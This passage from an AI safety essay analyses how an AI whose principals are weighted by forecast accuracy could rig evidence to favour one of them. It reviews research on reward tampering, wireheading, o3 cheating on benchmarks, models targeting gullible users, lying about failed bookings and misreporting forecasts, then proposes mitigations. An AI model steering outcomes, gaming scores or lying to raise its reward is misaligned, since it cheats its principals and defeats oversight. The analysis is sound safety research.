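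Alice's average weight is 0.5 throughout, so these weights are unriggable, but the AI still makes both people worse off on average. The theorem rules out only a loss that is certain for both, and here whoever gets funded ends up better off. If the forecasts accounted for the crossed wires, a reading of "low" would count as evidence for a high river, and the AI would gain nothing by crossing the wires.

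### The experiments

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the career example in a small simulated world. An agent starts with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. One square to the north is money, worth 10 to a banker, and one square to the south is a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. If the agent reaches either object without having asked a parent, each goal counts for half.

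They trained the agent with *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how good each action is in each situation, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. They treated the mother's answer as the correct goal. For comparison, they trained a second agent to pursue whatever goal the mother would name if asked, so its goal did not depend on whom it asked.

| What the parents would say | What the first agent learned to do | Score by its own measure | True score | Second agent's score |
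|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first set-up, the agent walks to its mother to get an answer that was already certain. The walk leaves it 0.4 worse off by either goal's standard, so this is a sacrifice with certainty. It goes because the banker's goal gets its full weight only once her answer is part of the history. An AI that opens the sluice and then funds a project it could have funded without opening it does much the same.

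In the second set-up, asking would commit the agent to the stethoscope, so it asks nobody and takes the money, which counts at half weight, just as the AI declined to run a test that Bob was likely to win. The agent scores 4.9 by its own measure, but its true score is −0.1 because it has done nothing that a doctor would value.

The third set-up is unriggable, and the agent asks its father only because he is nearer. His answer matches the mother's half the time. The agent averages 5.2 when the answers match and −0.3 when they don't, for an overall average of 2.45. The size of this loss depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as the authority. If they had chosen the father, the agent would have got the full 5.2. The −0.1 in the second set-up is stronger evidence of a fault, since both parents would have given the same answer.

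The results show that ordinary trial-and-error learning can find these behaviours without anyone programming them in. However, the simulated world had only 36 combinations of position and belief. The researchers also wrote the faulty learning rule themselves, so the experiments don't show how often developers would build such a rule by accident.

### How steering differs from tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes two ways for an agent to get a high reward without doing what its user wants. In *reward tampering*, the agent changes its objective to match reality, instead of the reverse. In *reward gaming*, it leaves the objective alone and exploits a mistake in how it is written.

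Their main example is a robot that gains a point for each diamond it brings to a goal area and loses one for each rock. If the robot can change the setting that makes rocks count against it, it does best by flipping that setting and bringing in both diamonds and rocks. It could also tape a picture of a diamond over its camera. Philosophers and AI researchers call an agent that stimulates its own reward in these ways a *wireheader*, after experiments in which rats pressed a bar to electrically stimulate the reward centres of their brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares those experiments to a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau, in which an agent uses a "delusion box" to raise the reward it observes.

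In another version, the robot has to learn from people whether rocks and diamonds are good or bad. An expert gives correct answers, while a fool approves of everything. A robot that takes all answers at face value will usually do better by asking the fool and collecting both rocks and diamonds. Everitt and Hutter call this *feedback tampering*. They also use the term for cases where the agent changes the people themselves, such as a social network that influences its users until they like whatever it shows them, or an AI that gives its user a drug that makes the user approve of anything.

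| Behaviour | What the agent alters | Is the written objective intact? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the reward function | The program that calculates its reward | No |
| Deceiving its own sensors | The observations that feed into the reward | Yes, but it receives false information |
| Changing what people want | The wishes that the agent learns from | Yes, but the agent learns a different goal from it |
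| Steering with the sluice | The river, and through it the weights | Yes, and the readings are true |
| Steering by tampering with the gauge | The reading, and through it the weights | Yes, but it receives false information |

Steering also affects Bob differently from changing what he wants. If the AI persuaded Bob to prefer Alice's project, he might be pleased with the result. After steering, he wants his own project as much as before, but his wishes get only a tenth of the total weight in the AI's objective.

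Everitt and Hutter test for a tampering incentive by tracing cause and effect. An agent has one if it can influence something that affects its reward other than through its own later actions. Under the realised score, steering meets this definition. The sluice affects the reading, the reading sets the weights, and the weights enter the score directly, even if the AI would fund the same project whatever the reading. Under the exact rule, with the hidden coin, a reading matters only because it helps the AI choose which project to fund. The AI then has an incentive to make the readings more informative, which is why it would give something up to see the colour of the cake.

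The fool illustrates the same difference. A robot that used Bayes' rule and knew that the fool approves of everything would learn nothing from his approval, so it would have no reason to seek it. But Everitt and Hutter warn that this protection works only if the robot has a correct account of how the feedback arises. If it mistakenly gave the fool and the expert equal credit, it might consult both and average their answers. In the sluice example, that account comes from Alice's and Bob's forecasts, which leave out the effect of the sluice. A reading that the AI produced therefore changes the weights as if it had come from an undisturbed river.

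An AI could also interfere to protect the weights it already has. Armstrong describes an agent that judges its future actions by its present goals and therefore resists learning new ones. In one version of Everitt and Hutter's example, the expert and the fool both chase the robot, and a robot that plans this way runs from both. Suppose the AI judged its plans by the starting weights, but knew that it would choose a project by the shifting weights and could not commit to one in advance. Leaving the river alone would be worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 3. Opening the sluice would be worth 0.5 × (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2) − 1 = 3.96. This AI would also open the sluice, to stop itself from funding Bob's project later.

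### Gaming or tampering?

The forum post *rigging is a form of wireheading* argues that rigging should be grouped with objective manipulation. It describes a bot that earns a reward for letting authorised users into the private part of a forum. The bot asks for a password to check whether a user is authorised. If it can only send a message asking for the password, its actions don't affect who is authorised. If it can send any message, it earns the most reward by telling everyone the password and then letting them all in. The bot was supposed to find out which users knew the password, but it has instead made sure that everyone knows it.

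The same argument applies to Alice's weight. It was meant to measure how well she predicts, but once the AI opens the sluice, it mostly measures what the AI did. The AI then pursues a mix of goals that it chose because it was easy to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues compare riggability to Everitt and Hutter's feedback tampering incentive.

The case that the agent is not manipulating its own objective starts from the formula for V. For each complete history, adding up the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after that history, gives a single number. The agent maximises this one function of histories and never alters it. If the realised scores in the sluice example were prize money in a game, opening the sluice would be good play. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from this combined function whether the learning process behind it was riggable, so they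 criticise the learning process and not the agent's behaviour.

A reader of the forum post similarly objected that knowing a password is a poor proxy for having permission. On this view, the developers measured the wrong thing and the bot did as they asked.

Steering is both reward gaming and feedback tampering. It games the realised score, because the AI exploits a badly written formula without changing it. It also tampers with the feedback that sets the weights, because the AI produces the evidence that determines whose goals it will serve. The developers wrote the score, but Alice and Bob agreed to a fair test of their predictions, so "manipulation" is the better word from their point of view.

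The distinction matters for security. Everitt and Hutter note that developers might protect a reward function by isolating or encrypting it, though they doubt this would stop a capable enough agent. Neither measure would prevent steering with the sluice, because the AI never needs access to the program that calculates its score.

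## Do present AI systems show the behaviours this would require?

Nobody appears to have tested the whole mechanism by training a model to serve principals who hold different beliefs and are weighted by how well they predict. Armstrong and colleagues trained small agents that learned to pick which parent to ask, but those parents made no forecasts. Research on *language models*, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents, has examined the mechanism's ingredients separately: how well models forecast, whether they learn to favour people who are easy to satisfy, how often they interfere with the measure of their own success, and whether they pick evidence to suit a conclusion.

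*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to examining this behaviour. It tested 26 language models on serving several users at once. Its formula is a weighted sum of the users' utilities, like Harsanyi's, but the researchers fixed the weights before each task. For example, a chief executive's instructions took precedence over an engineer's when they conflicted, while everyone counted equally in scheduling a meeting. Nothing a model observed could change the weights, so the models had no incentive to steer whose beliefs proved right.

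The models still often failed to keep their priorities stable when users wanted different things. The most likely reason is confusion, because the chat software put every user's messages, labelled by name, into the slot for a single user. An experiment on steering would have to rule out confusion, since a model that loses track of whose request takes priority could switch from Bob's to Alice's by accident.

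Other researchers have studied loyalty to one principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests 13 models that act for one person among other people, and finds that the available methods for reducing leaks also make the models refuse more legitimate requests. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains a small model to keep its principal's secrets and ignore information that another party has planted. In both cases the AI has one principal whose interests come first, so it cannot gain by changing how much each person counts.

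### Forecasting who will win

An AI that chooses which tests to run in order to favour one principal needs some idea of whose belief each test will support. The best systems could now make such predictions on many subjects. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments that compare professional forecasters with AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

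If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time. That implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so one team could be several points better than the other. The result also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and professionals took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually.

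Other comparisons give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers a separate benchmark, where AI systems compete with people who have exceptional forecasting records. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was first in the Summer Metaculus Cup on August 20 and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. The Cup is open to people and machines. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places.

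The two teams tied on average, but the gap between their scores varied a lot from question to question, so they cannot have given the same probabilities each time. An AI this good would therefore often disagree with its principals, and it would often be right when it did, because most principals are not professional forecasters.

However, bots in these tournaments forecast events that they cannot influence. To decide to open the sluice, an AI has to predict how doing so will affect the gauge, which the tournaments do not measure. They are better evidence of an AI's ability to choose between tests. Forecasting skill is also not itself a warning sign, since any planner needs it, and under the exact rule the AI's own forecast would not affect its choice.

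### Learning who is easy to satisfy

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users, whom the researchers called "gameable", gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, while the rest preferred sound advice.

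Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and to advise everyone else properly. It distinguished the two groups using descriptions of their character and earlier conversations. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original model. The same training also made larger models from another family, Gemma-2, behave much worse.

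The model learned which users would give a good rating for little effort, and treated them differently. That resembles the AI's preference for Alice's project over Bob's, but it doesn't resemble opening the sluice, because every user's rating counted equally throughout and encouraging a gullible user took nothing from anyone else.

Another scenario from Williams and colleagues is closer to steering, though they admit the set-up is unrealistic. The simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead, which changed what happened outside the conversation and improved its ratings.

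The innocent explanation is that the model had no strategy and learned to associate descriptions of a certain kind of user with an encouraging tone, because training rewarded encouraging replies to those users. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the written reasoning whether it is right, because the model nearly always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Training on the realised score could still produce steering in the same way, without a strategy.

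The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour. In one task, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, and the chatbot learned to lie that the booking had gone through. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead, which was a harder-to-notice way to get a good rating. A developer who locked the sluice but left the AI free to choose its tests might see something similar.

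Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, later repeated the targeting with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained it to answer users who asked whether a delusional idea was true. Summaries of earlier conversations showed whether each user trusted AI or was sceptical of it. The reward favoured agreeing with trusting users and giving sensible answers to sceptical ones. Every trained version they examined agreed with trusting users' delusions at least 20% of the time.

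The model rarely mentioned in its written reasoning why it agreed with some users and corrected others. When the researchers kept the model's parameters fixed and had another AI search for high-scoring written instructions, the instructions openly described the tactic. These results are evidence about how easily an auditor could detect targeting. They are weaker evidence about how often it would arise unprompted, because the researchers designed the reward to encourage it.

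Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested models by instructing them instead of training them. They first recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended to a customer, then secretly told the model to promote the other one. For example, one model had advised an airline customer to take a $420 refund. After the instruction, it recommended a $150 voucher and gave the customer's shortage of money as the reason. Fourteen of the models promoted the option they were told to. Among the nine open models, the share of replies promoting that option rose from 13.9% without the instruction to 54.1% with it.

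The researchers also compared customers who disclosed a difficulty with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite. Under the instruction, the open models exploited the customer's situation 10.4 percentage points more often when the customer was short of money, and 6.7 points more often when the customer was distressed. But they exploited customers who said they did not understand the subject 3.4 points less often than those who said they did, which counts against a general habit of exploiting whoever is weakest. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden option in at most 2.1% of replies, so at least one recent model largely resists such instructions.

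Obedience explains most of this behaviour. Developers train models to prioritise the deploying company's instructions over the customer's, and a salesperson told to push a voucher will naturally look for arguments in what the customer has said. The models did not choose whom to favour, as an AI steering which principal's beliefs prove right would have to do.

### Interfering with the measure

Language models sometimes interfere with how their success is measured. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks, HCAST, and in about 30% of runs on another, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated at some point in every run.

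METR, which evaluates AI models, suggests that the difference arose because o3 could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. That would matter for shifting weights, because an AI that knows the principals' forecasts and the formula for the weights can work out how much it would benefit from each reading. But METR also notes that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and that the model acted through different software.

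Rates of cheating vary a lot between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on its tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 13.9% of the time. R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 both tried to change the constraints of a task to succeed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a related model that had not gone through the same reinforcement learning and cheated only 0.6% of the time. The difference suggests that reinforcement learning encouraged the cheating, although the comparison covers only one family of models. The survey warns against pooling rates from different tests. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier.

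Changing a constraint is similar to tampering with the gauge, because it raises the score without improving the work. But it doesn't involve choosing between people, and opening the sluice, unlike changing a constraint, breaks no rule of the scoring system. Many such cases may also be innocent, because the model may have treated getting a high score as the task.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested something closer to a false reading. They gave language models text versions of small grid puzzles designed for AI safety research. In one puzzle, the agent has to water tomatoes, but when it stands on a particular square, all the tomatoes look watered whether they are or not. The table gives the average score each model appeared to earn and the score it really earned.

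| Model | Apparent score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

One would expect these gaps from agents that spend time on the deceptive square. But the researchers did not tell the models what the goal was, so a model could have stood on the square without understanding what it did. Behaviour was misleading in another puzzle, where Qwen3-235B-Thinking seemed to accept being switched off, which counts as safe, but had mistaken the square that interrupts it for an object to collect.

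Not knowing the goal explains only part of the models' failures. In a boat-racing puzzle, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its true score from −9.06 to 21.96, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction. In smaller models, the gap between apparent and true scores grew during reinforcement learning on puzzles of this kind.

### Choosing the evidence

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents a data set and a question, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief on one side of the debate, followed by a request to analyse the data rigorously, but no request for a particular result. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, then chose one of the hundred to report. Twenty agents worked on each side of four such questions.

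The agents tended to report results that supported the beliefs they started with. On immigration, the average difference between the two sides was 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human research teams with opposing views who used the same data. A difference of 0.008 remained after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, so an auditor who read only the reports would have found little to object to.

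The logs of the discarded analyses show how this happened. Both sides got almost the same results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when each agent picked its final report.

Only some of this behaviour would help an AI that wanted to influence the shifting weights. Those weights depend on everything the AI observes, so leaving a result out of the report would affect them only if the developers calculated them from the report. Choosing what to look at next could affect them in either case, so the drift between rounds is the better analogue of running test X and skipping test Y.

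The agents may have been playing the part their instructions gave them. They may also have reasoned as people with strong beliefs do, by examining surprising results more closely than expected ones. When an agent with pro-immigration instructions found a small negative effect, it suspected differences between countries were the cause and adjusted for them. An agent with the opposite instructions took a similar result as evidence for its view. Either response is defensible, but a series of such choices can produce opposite conclusions from noise, as the shuffled data show. Nobody rewarded the agents for favouring a side, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would learn to do so.

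*Inference after coding agents* (2026) examines agents that had to choose how to measure employment and how to set up a statistical comparison. They picked an option 2 to 12.6 times as often when it gave the most statistically significant result, though they also seem to have considered which options were sensible. Their reported p-values bunched just below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Two AI reviewers nevertheless judged up to 99.5% of the analyses sound.

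*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Researchers openly asked two coding agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the result closest to a hypothesis. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and the margins of error overlapped. The first agent changed its verdicts more than its analyses. It set no rule for what would count as support in 12 of its 20 plans, and it declared the hypothesis supported in at least 10 of those 12. Under ordinary instructions, it set no rule in 9 plans and declared support in 2 of them.

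A slanted verdict would not affect a formula that calculates the weights directly from the readings, so it would harm Bob less than selective testing would. The studies' results may differ partly because the amount of searching differed, since Miao and colleagues found hardly any gap after one round and a clear gap after ten.

### An experiment on the whole mechanism

Researchers could test for steering by writing several hundred short scenarios with the same structure as the sluice example but different settings, such as a river gauge, a pilot study or a sales report. Each scenario would state what each project is worth to Alice and to Bob, the probability each of them assigns to each reading, and what it costs to interfere. The model would decide whether to interfere, see the reading and then fund a project. A simulator would generate the readings, so the researchers would know the true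 probabilities.

Researchers would train one copy of a language model on the realised score, with the shifting weights that Critch and Russell derived and the usual rescaling. They would train a control copy of the same starting model on the corrected score. With the original numbers, the control copy's training would be erratic, because a low reading with the sluice open would be very rare and score very highly. If opening the sluice made "high" only 90% likely, the two readings would instead score 4 and about 4.44, still averaging 4.4.

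The table shows what each copy should expect with this weaker sluice. Alice and Bob still lose 1 each when the AI opens it.

| Scenario | Realised score: leave shut | Realised score: open | Corrected score: leave shut | Corrected score: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original projects and forecasts | 5.4 | 7.28 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| "High" is only 10% likely with the sluice shut | 2.52 | 7.28 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
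| Bob's project is worth 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Alice and Bob both say 50% | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| The sluice is downstream and cannot affect the gauge | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

Only the copy trained on the realised score should open the sluice, and only in the first two scenarios. The other three scenarios check for innocent explanations. A model that had merely learned to use any control it was given would also open the downstream sluice, and one that had learned to associate the sluice with success would open it even when Alice and Bob agreed about the river. The researchers should also swap the names and the readings at random, so that neither copy could do well by always favouring Alice or always raising the river.

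Varying how much each principal loses when the sluice opens would give a sharper test. In the original scenario, the copy trained on the realised score should open the sluice if that loss is below 2.88. If "high" is only 10% likely with the sluice shut, the limit should rise to 5.76. A model whose limit rose like this would be responding to its own forecast of who would be proved right. The control copy should leave the sluice shut whatever the loss.

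Researchers could use the same set-up to test for selective evidence gathering by offering tests X and Y instead of the sluice. The copy trained on the realised score should choose X. The control copy should have no preference, so the researchers would have to list the tests in random order. This part would need more training runs, because Y would give the control copy a reward of 45 one time in ten and 1 the rest of the time.

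METR's results are a reason to run the experiment twice, once with the scoring formula in the model's instructions and once without. A model that opened the sluice after reading the formula might only be doing what it thought its developers wanted. If it did so after seeing only its scores, it would have learned to steer from the reward. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting the number of independent runs and checking whether a behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. Here, the researchers could check for persistence by switching the first copy to the corrected score and training it further.

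A failure to steer would be harder to interpret, because a model that had never tried opening the sluice would leave it shut whatever the incentive. Çağatan and Zhao found that their models settled on the first strategy that earned some reward and never discovered better ones. Early in training, the simulator should therefore open the sluice at random in about a tenth of the episodes, for both copies, so that each sees how opening it affects the gauge and the score.

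## Which designs remove the incentive, and what does each cost?

The surest way to stop an AI from steering is to keep the principals' weights fixed, but that also cancels the bet that persuaded Bob to join. The other designs keep some or all of the betting, but each requires information that may be hard to get.

### Fixed weights

Suppose the AI permanently gives Alice and Bob a weight of 0.5 each and uses its own forecast for the facts. It then funds Alice's project and leaves the river alone. No reading can change either person's weight, so the AI has no reason to cause a reading, avoid one or spend resources to see one.

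Bob gets nothing from this plan, compared with the 1.8 he expected from the bet. Raising his fixed weight doesn't produce a compromise, because the AI funds only Alice's project until Bob's weight reaches 5/6, and only Bob's project above that. A lottery would give each of them a chance, but it can fail to keep both in the deal when the bet would succeed. Suppose Alice has another offer worth 3 to her and Bob has one worth 1.5 to him. To turn those offers down, Alice would need at least a 30% chance of winning the lottery and Bob at least a 75% chance, which add up to 105%, so no lottery can satisfy both. The bet can, because by their own beliefs it is worth 9 to Alice and 1.8 to Bob.

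Fixed weights can match the bet in one narrow case. With weights of exactly 1/6 for Alice and 5/6 for Bob, both projects score about 1.67, and the developers could tell the AI to break the tie with the gauge. Alice and Bob would then have their bet, and the AI would leave the river alone because it gains nothing by changing who wins. But if Alice's project were worth 10.1, the tie would disappear and the AI would fund hers every time. The cake example has no such tie, so no fixed weight there can match the bet.

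Alice and Bob could also bet money on the river privately, but this can restore the motive to interfere, because an AI that serves them both will count their winnings. Suppose Alice bets on a high reading, and the stake is worth 4 to her, because she is short of money, and 1 to Bob. With equal weights, a high reading adds 1.5 to the AI's score and a low one subtracts 1.5. Opening the sluice makes a high reading 49 percentage points more likely, which raises the expected score by 0.49 × 3 = 1.47, while the lost water lowers it by only 1. The AI would therefore open the sluice, and Bob would lose a rigged bet even though the weights stayed equal.

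Some economists distrust gains that exist only when people disagree about the facts, so they would say that fixed weights give up very little. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that the Pareto principle treats agreement for conflicting reasons the same as agreement for shared reasons. He thinks only agreement for shared reasons should bind a group.

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) count a change as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it by their own beliefs and would also prefer it under some single set of probabilities shared by all. The second condition excludes trades that people want only because their beliefs are incompatible, since they cannot both be right. It still allows trade based on different tastes, which cannot be wrong.

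The river bet fails this test when the alternative is a fair coin toss for the money. If Alice and Bob shared one probability for "high", Alice would prefer the bet to the coin only if that probability were above 50%, and Bob only if it were below. But the bet passes when the alternative is no deal, because any shared probability between 0 and 1 gives both of them a chance at the money. So the agreement to share an AI passes the test, and only the choice of a gauge over a coin fails it.

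*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) rejects an arrangement if it does worse than some alternative under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. In one example, two people bet on the filling of a pillow and can settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open. Whoever is right, their combined money is unchanged and the pillow is destroyed. The same reasoning counts against an AI that spends its principals' resources to find out the colour of a cake.

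Their criterion also rejects the cake bet, which produces a total of 30 when sharing would have produced 40. In the river case, whether it rejects the bet depends on how we match the two people's scales. With the original numbers, the bet yields an expected total between 2.8 and 9.2, depending on which average of the two forecasts we use, while always funding Alice's project yields 10. If Bob's project also counted as 10, both plans would yield 10, and the criterion would not reject the bet.

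One reply is that adults have a right to bet. Alice and Bob each know what the other thinks, nobody has deceived them, and an outsider who cancels the bet overrules both. This reply is strong when people stake what is theirs, but weaker when a government stakes its citizens' welfare on its own forecasts, which the citizens may not share. By themselves, the two criteria imply only that we shouldn't count Alice's and Bob's hopes as a benefit, not that anyone should forbid the bet. Even someone who fully accepts the reply has reason to object to the realised score, because a right to bet with each other is no reason to let the AI that settles the bet gain from one result.

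### A forecast for every action

Developers could keep the realised score and ask Alice and Bob for a forecast conditional on each action the AI might take. With the earlier figures, once both understand the sluice, an AI that thinks the undisturbed river is 50% likely to be high will leave it shut. But if the AI agrees with Bob that "high" is only 10% likely, it still opens the sluice to spoil the test.

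The design also needs a rule for actions that nobody foresaw. Carrying over the old forecasts recreates the original problem. Developers might instead freeze the weights after any action without a forecast, so that the next reading doesn't change them. Opening the sluice would then score 4, since the AI would fund Alice's project at a weight of 0.5 and lose 1 for the water. That is below the 5.4 from leaving the river alone, but above the 2.52 that the AI expects when it agrees with Bob. Freezing therefore lets the AI cancel any bet that it expects to lower its score, by first doing something that nobody forecast.

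A stricter rule would forbid unforeseen actions. If nobody had thought to ask Alice and Bob about opening the sluice, the AI could not open it to save a cracking dam. Every action also differs in some detail from the foreseen ones, so somebody would have to decide which differences matter.

The AI could describe each new action to its principals and ask for their forecasts before acting. This seems more promising, but the forecasts would depend on the AI's explanation. Opening the sluice scores 4 if the AI convinces both people that it works, 7.93 if it convinces neither, and 8.01 if it convinces only Alice. An AI that maximises its realised score therefore has an incentive to convince only Alice. Developers could require it to send both people the same message, but that message might still convince only Alice if she is an engineer and Bob isn't.

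### The corrected score

The likelihood-ratio correction divides the weights by the AI's own probability for what happened, which makes the expected score equal to the exact rule's. Alice and Bob therefore keep all the betting that the exact rule allows, but the correction also keeps that rule's faults.

The correction relies on an accurate forecast from the AI, which has a strong incentive to give a false one. Suppose it opens the sluice, knowing that a "high" reading is 99% likely, but reports 50%. After a high reading, the corrected weights are 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. These are the same as the uncorrected weights, so the AI again expects 7.93.

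A bigger lie gives the AI a much higher expected score. If the AI reports that "high" was only 1% likely, a high reading gives Alice a weight of 45 and Bob a weight of 5, and the AI's expected score is about 396. Even with the sluice shut, the same lie would give an expected score of about 225. The score grows without limit as the reported probability of what actually happens approaches zero.

Accidental forecasting errors can also do harm. Suppose developers train the AI on real results, using a separate forecasting system to calculate the correction. If that system estimates that an open sluice makes "high" 70% likely when the true figure is 99%, runs with the sluice open will average about 5.67 and runs with it shut 5.4, so training would favour opening it. In this example, the forecast for the open sluice must exceed roughly 73% to prevent that. More generally, training would reward the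 AI for finding actions whose effects the forecasting system underestimates.

The developers therefore need honest conditional forecasts from a source with no stake in the weights. Rewarding one forecaster for accuracy isn't enough if the forecasts help to decide what happens. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital deciding which patients should get extra care. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the hospital provides the care, and the forecaster is scored on the 20% forecast, whose outcome is harder to predict than it would be at 90%. The forecaster can expect a better score by falsely claiming that care would raise the chance of death above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care, and the forecaster is scored only on the 90% forecast, which is correct.

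Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and rewards each one with the difference between their own accuracy score and the average score of the others. If the hospital picks an action with a predictable outcome, everyone's accuracy score rises together and the differences stay the same, so nobody gains by influencing the choice. For each action, the hospital uses whichever forecast looks best for the patient. If one forecaster lies about the benefits of care, a rival can tell the truth, get the hospital to provide the care, and score higher than the liar when the outcome is known.

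Hudson proves that the decision-maker takes their preferred action in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no forecaster could gain by changing their own report. Only zero-sum payments of this kind can achieve this. In a toy environment, training on such payments also made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

In the sluice example, two forecasting systems could each state how likely "high" is with the sluice open and with it shut, and developers could use their answers in the correction. The AI could then no longer reach 396 by lying. But Hudson's main result gives forecasters a strict reason to be honest only about the action actually taken. If the sluice stays shut, nobody finds out whether 99% was the right figure for an open one. A large falsehood about the open sluice is still risky because a rival forecaster might exploit it, but moderate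 errors can persist.

Hudson describes a decision rule that strictly rewards honesty about every action. Whenever the forecasters disagree about an action, the decision-maker takes an action they disagree about. This works only if all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If their estimates are slightly off, the decision-maker in effect picks at random, and might open the sluice because one forecaster said 98% and the other said 99%.

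The main theorem also assumes that the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the argument requires them to care only about their forecasting rewards. Two copies of the AI that earns the corrected score would not qualify, because each would gain far more from a false forecast than it could lose to the other. Developers would have to build the forecasters separately and prevent the AI from influencing them.

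### Settling by what would have happened

Developers could also let the weights depend on what the gauge would have shown if the AI had left the river alone. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope in an hour's time. That agent can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward somebody would have written had nobody switched it on, it can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

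The general construction turns any learning process into one that the agent's actions cannot influence. It begins with a *default policy*, which is a fixed description of how the agent might have behaved. For each environment the agent might be in,

P(R | environment) = Σ_h P(h | default policy, environment) × P(R | h).

The formula averages the probability that the original learning process would have given the goal R after each history the default policy would have produced in that environment. The agent's real actions don't appear in the formula, so they cannot change which goals are right in that environment, though they can help the agent find out which environment it is in.

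In the sluice example, the default is to leave the sluice shut. Alice's final weight is then 0.9 if the undisturbed river would have given a high reading and 0.1 otherwise. Opening the sluice changes the gauge reading but not these weights. It also destroys the evidence needed to set them, because the extra water makes the gauge read "high" almost regardless of the natural level. Someone still has to set the weights, and the AI's incentive depends on how they do it.

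| How the developers set the weights | AI thinks a natural "high" is 50% likely | AI thinks it is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Sluice shut, natural level read from the gauge | 5.4 | 2.52 |
| Sluice open, a second gauge shows the natural level | 4.4 | 1.52 |
| Sluice open, weights averaged over the AI's honest forecast | 4 | 0.8 |
| Sluice open, bet cancelled and weights kept at 0.5 | 4 | 4 |

A second gauge above the sluice removes the incentive, and so does an honest estimate from the AI. Cancelling the bet when nobody knows the natural level lets an AI that agrees with Bob gain by opening the sluice, from 2.52 to 4. An outside expert could unintentionally create the same incentive. If the expert puts the chance of a natural "high" above about 32% when the AI thinks it is 10%, the AI does better to open the sluice and let the expert decide.

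An honest estimate is hard to get. An AI that opened the sluice and then reported that the river would certainly have been high anyway would score 9 − 1 = 8, and no later reading could prove it wrong. Paying rival forecasters doesn't fully solve this, because the default is an action that nobody took, and Hudson's payments give forecasters the weakest reason to be honest about such actions.

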